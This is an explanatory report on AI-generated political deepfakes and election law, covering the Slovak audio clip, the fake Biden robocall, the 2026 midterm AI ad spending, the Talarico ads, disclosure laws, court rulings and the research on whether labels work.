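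The revived service is running only as a restricted test. In May 2026 TrueMedia's *How It Works* described a closed beta with a waiting list, and on 1 December visitors to the TrueMedia site still had to request access. Approved users can check images and audio. TrueMedia's *Tools* lists video, which the original service handled from the start, as "to come". The new service is meant only for people in the United States, according to TrueMedia's *Privacy Policy* (2026), whereas the old one had users worldwide.

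Georgetown has also dropped Etzioni's rule against judging facts. The new platform checks for AI manipulation and also has a "veracity check", which assesses whether text is true or false. A person reviews every decision a model makes.

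## Did the flood of forgeries arrive, and has the law restrained it?

By the time TrueMedia.org launched, two recent cases, in Slovakia and New Hampshire, had made political fakes look like a real danger.

### The wave that did not come in 2024

Two days before Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023, an audio clip spread online in which the liberal party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The clip appeared during the legally required silence before voting, when the news media had little freedom to rebut it. Šimečka's party then lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five percentage points.

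Nobody has established how many votes the clip changed, and Smer had led many polls before it appeared. Some commentators called the Slovak election the first swung by a deepfake. The researchers Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik disputed that in 2024, arguing that the deepfake story drew attention away from Slovaks' low trust in institutions and from politicians who spread disinformation themselves.

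In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November instead of voting in the primary. A consultant working for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's Democratic rivals, was behind the call and had hired someone to create the voice, Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* (CNN, March 2026). Biden won the primary, and The American Prospect judges that the call had limited impact.

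In January 2025, two months after the American election, Etzioni admitted to GeekWire that "there wasn't the tsunami of disinformation that we were worried about." He was then closing TrueMedia.org. There had been plenty of deepfakes, he said, but fewer than he expected. *Part V*, a review by the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, likewise found no widespread effect of AI on voters' views or behaviour. But it drew on a tracker of media coverage, which can only include fakes that journalists noticed.

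Etzioni stood by his warning. He said that society was still not prepared for a large, coordinated attack with generative AI, and that one could still come even though none had in 2024. The absence of an attack in one election does not refute his claim, since a society can be unprepared for an attack that nobody attempts, but it does not support the claim either.

The American Prospect suggests two reasons for the calm. AI images from 2024 often had visible flaws, such as hands with too many fingers, and campaigns feared a public backlash if voters caught them using AI. By 2026 both restraints had weakened.

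### The ads of 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its count for the 2026 midterms rose from 33 ads and about $20 million in May to 164 ads and just under $80 million in early September, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that by 11 October the project had found 220 videos, with spending of more than $137 million. The final figure in the press was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, takes the $187 million figure from the journalism institute Poynter.

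In the October count, Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. Deck gives them 90% of the ads, but that may be their share of the spending, since it is so close to the earlier spending figure. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters had been more receptive to the technology. Democrats also used it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California posted a video of Donald Trump crying in handcuffs, and Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* reports that Jasmine Crockett, a Texas congresswoman, used AI to enlarge a crowd in one of her ads.

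These totals estimate what sponsors spent to run ads made at least partly with AI, so they do not measure forgery. An ad counts even if AI only supplied a stock shot of a handshake. The totals also leave out ads whose use of AI nobody spotted.

More than 70% of the videos in the October count had no AI disclaimer. In September, 69% of the ads had none, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. The true proportion without labels may be higher, because the Wesleyan researchers find AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers.

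### A fake Talarico reads real posts

James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was a frequent target. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, released an 85-second online ad in which an AI-generated Talarico speaks to the camera for more than a minute. He reads from posts that the real Talarico wrote, mostly in 2021, about race, religion and transgender issues. Between posts, he praises them with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". Dale found no evidence that Talarico ever made those remarks.

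A narrator calls the performance a "dramatic reading". The words "AI GENERATED" appear in a bottom corner for about three seconds near the start, then become smaller and fainter for more than a minute, and are slightly larger and darker for the last five seconds. Hany Farid, the digital forensics researcher, called the face and voice very good and told Dale that he had missed the label on first viewing. A person familiar with the committee's thinking defended the ad by saying that the words were Talarico's own, but had no comment on the added remarks.

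Other ads departed further from what the candidates had said. In September, Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, released "King James", in which a fake Talarico rewrites the Bible and gives a monologue on gender and Christianity. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) traces several lines to things Talarico had said, but the campaign had removed the context, changed some of the wording and joined the pieces into a speech he never gave. In Georgia, a Republican congressman's campaign showed a fake Senator Jon Ossoff saying that he had seen a farm only on Instagram. A harmless example came from supporters of a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, who showed him as Batman.

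Unlike with the Slovak clip and the New Hampshire call, viewers of these ads could usually find out who had made them. Paxton, for example, appears at the end of "King James" to say he approved it. A covert forger, foreign or domestic, hides the source and usually needs the audience to believe the recording is real, whereas an attack ad may work even on people who know it is fake.

Etzioni made a similar distinction in October 2026. He argued that the AI political ads he had predicted had arrived, but from American campaigns instead of foreign operatives. The advertising figures support his claim that the ads had arrived. They are weak evidence about foreign operatives, who can post fakes for free and would not appear in a record of paid advertising.

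### What the law asks of bots, ads and impersonators

In 2017, Etzioni called for a law requiring AI systems to disclose that they are not human. By July 2019, California had a narrow version in force, which forbids using a bot online to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law applies to a chatbot that poses as a voter, but not to a forged video that a human posts.

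A separate federal rule covers telephone calls. Weeks after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that robocalls may not use an AI-generated voice unless the recipient has explicitly consented, according to Chiacchiaro's *Generative AI and Electoral Communications*.

No federal rule governs AI in political ads. State laws vary, and about 20 states have none. Counts of the states with laws differ slightly depending on the date and on what is counted as a law. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported 28 in March, Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* later reported around 29 with laws in effect, and *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide on a law firm's site, lists more than 30 by June.

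Most of these laws require a label. Colorado and Washington also require one in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture or sound. Many of the laws apply only to campaigns, so they don't require ordinary users who spread a fake to label it.

A smaller group of states bans some deepfakes outright. Minnesota and Texas ban them for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. As written, the Texas law of 2019 is among the strictest in the country. A person who makes and publishes a deepfake video within 30 days of an election, intending to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result, faces up to a year in jail. But the law did not apply to the Talarico ads, because the NRSC released its video more than seven months before the November vote and, Common Dreams reports, the law covers only state races, which excludes the US Senate. A bill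 to require labels on AI ads passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the state Senate, according to The Texas Tribune's *AI enters the race* (2026).

Few cases have tested the state laws. Jackson (2026), in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, reports that Michigan's had been used once, when a state senate candidate sued over a false portrayal. One of the law's sponsors credits it with keeping the state's fakes to obvious satire, but Jackson doesn't compare Michigan with states that lack such a law. In Oregon, officials were investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican congressional candidate, had broken the state's disclosure law with a series of videos. OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, called it a test case in July, after Lockwood had lost the primary. An investigation that outlasts the election can still lead to a penalty,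 but voters will already have seen the ad without its label.

People can be held liable for impersonation without a special law about AI. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the Biden call, $6 million in 2024, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His case was about as favourable to prosecutors as such cases get, since investigators had identified him and he admitted arranging the call.

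Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, would build on this approach. He told Jackson that if deception is the concern, it should not matter whether someone used AI, Photoshop or an actor. A general rule against deception would not go out of date with each new tool. But someone would still have to decide when a political message is deceptive, and American courts are wary of letting the government do that.

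### Free speech limits both bans and labels

The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including satire and many false statements. In 2024, California passed a law against materially deceptive AI content about candidates near an election. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign ad using a clone of her voice, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes pose real risks, but held that the law restricted far too much protected speech and that the usual answer to false speech is more speech.

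The judge also objected to the law's exemption for labeled parody, which required a label so large that it would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. A faint label in the corner is easy to miss, but if legislators require one that nobody can miss, it may drown out the message and the requirement may fail in court.

Satire is also hard to distinguish from deception. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* reports that New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor over an AI ad without the required label, and the Republican replied that it was satire. A Batman costume makes satire obvious, but the NRSC's version of Talarico wears a blazer and an open-collared shirt, which give viewers no such signal.

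### Labels and persuasion

A label can fail because viewers miss it or because the ad influences them even when they see it. Brennen told Jackson that, according to research, voters typically do not notice disclaimers in political ads. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told Reuters that research also suggests disclaimers do not stop false ads from persuading voters.

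One explanation, from Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, is that someone who watches a politician say something offensive may keep the bad feeling even while knowing the scene is synthetic. This would also explain why a campaign might pay to have a fake Talarico read posts that it could have printed on the screen. Farid thinks seeing a candidate read the words "lands differently", and considers that a form of deception.

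The 2026 ads may not have changed many votes. Brennen also said that political ads usually do not change voters' minds about candidates, whether or not they use AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that voters on both left and right distrust AI, and that Paxton might have done better to rely on Talarico's real quotations alone. If she is right, a visible label might discourage campaigns from using AI even if it does not persuade viewers, but campaigns that do use AI have good reason to keep the label small.

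### Etzioni's rule of consent

In the GeekWire column *Etzioni on AI* of 25 October, Etzioni (2026) proposed that these ads not air without a plain-language label if the person shown did not agree.

The rule depends on consent, not on the use of AI, so it is narrower than Etzioni's 2018 demand for labels on any AI-based content. A campaign could use an AI handshake, or an AI version of its own candidate, without a label. The NRSC would have to label its fake Talarico, even though most of the words were real, because Talarico never agreed to the performance. Consent is also easier to establish than the intent to deceive that prosecutors must prove under the Texas law.

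A label requirement restricts less speech than a ban, so the rule would probably have a better chance in court than California's law did, if the label were a reasonable size. The words "or doesn't air" would probably require Congress to create an exception to the federal law that forbids broadcast stations to censor candidates' ads. Online platforms can already refuse ads.

The evidence on labels counts more heavily against the proposal. Plain language helps only viewers who read it, and the NRSC's label, "AI GENERATED", was already plain but too small and low in contrast. The rule also works only on sponsors who buy advertising under their own names, so it could apply to the ads of 2026 but would have had no effect on the Slovak clip.

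### Real recordings that people call fake

Some experts consider false denials a greater danger than false recordings. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that the main harm of AI media is the liar's dividend, not that fakes will dupe people. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was an AI fake, although many people had filmed the event. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, a project on trustworthy digital records, gave The American Prospect an example from 2026, when people dismissed genuine videos of Alex Pretti in a confrontation with immigration officers days before a fatal encounter with them in Minneapolis.

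Cases like these prove only that people try the tactic. The best evidence on whether it works comes from survey experiments that Schiff ran with Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Natália Bueno between 2020 and 2022, with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician falsely dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but made little difference when they had watched a video of it.

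The finding about video was reassuring, but the experiments took place before realistic AI video was cheap and common. Voters who have since watched a fake Talarico talk for more than a minute have a better reason to believe a politician who disowns a real recording. Ridout already sees voters tempted to conclude that they cannot know what to believe, and so to believe nothing. Labeling fakes helps little with that, because real recordings have no label and neither do most of the AI ads the Wesleyan researchers found.
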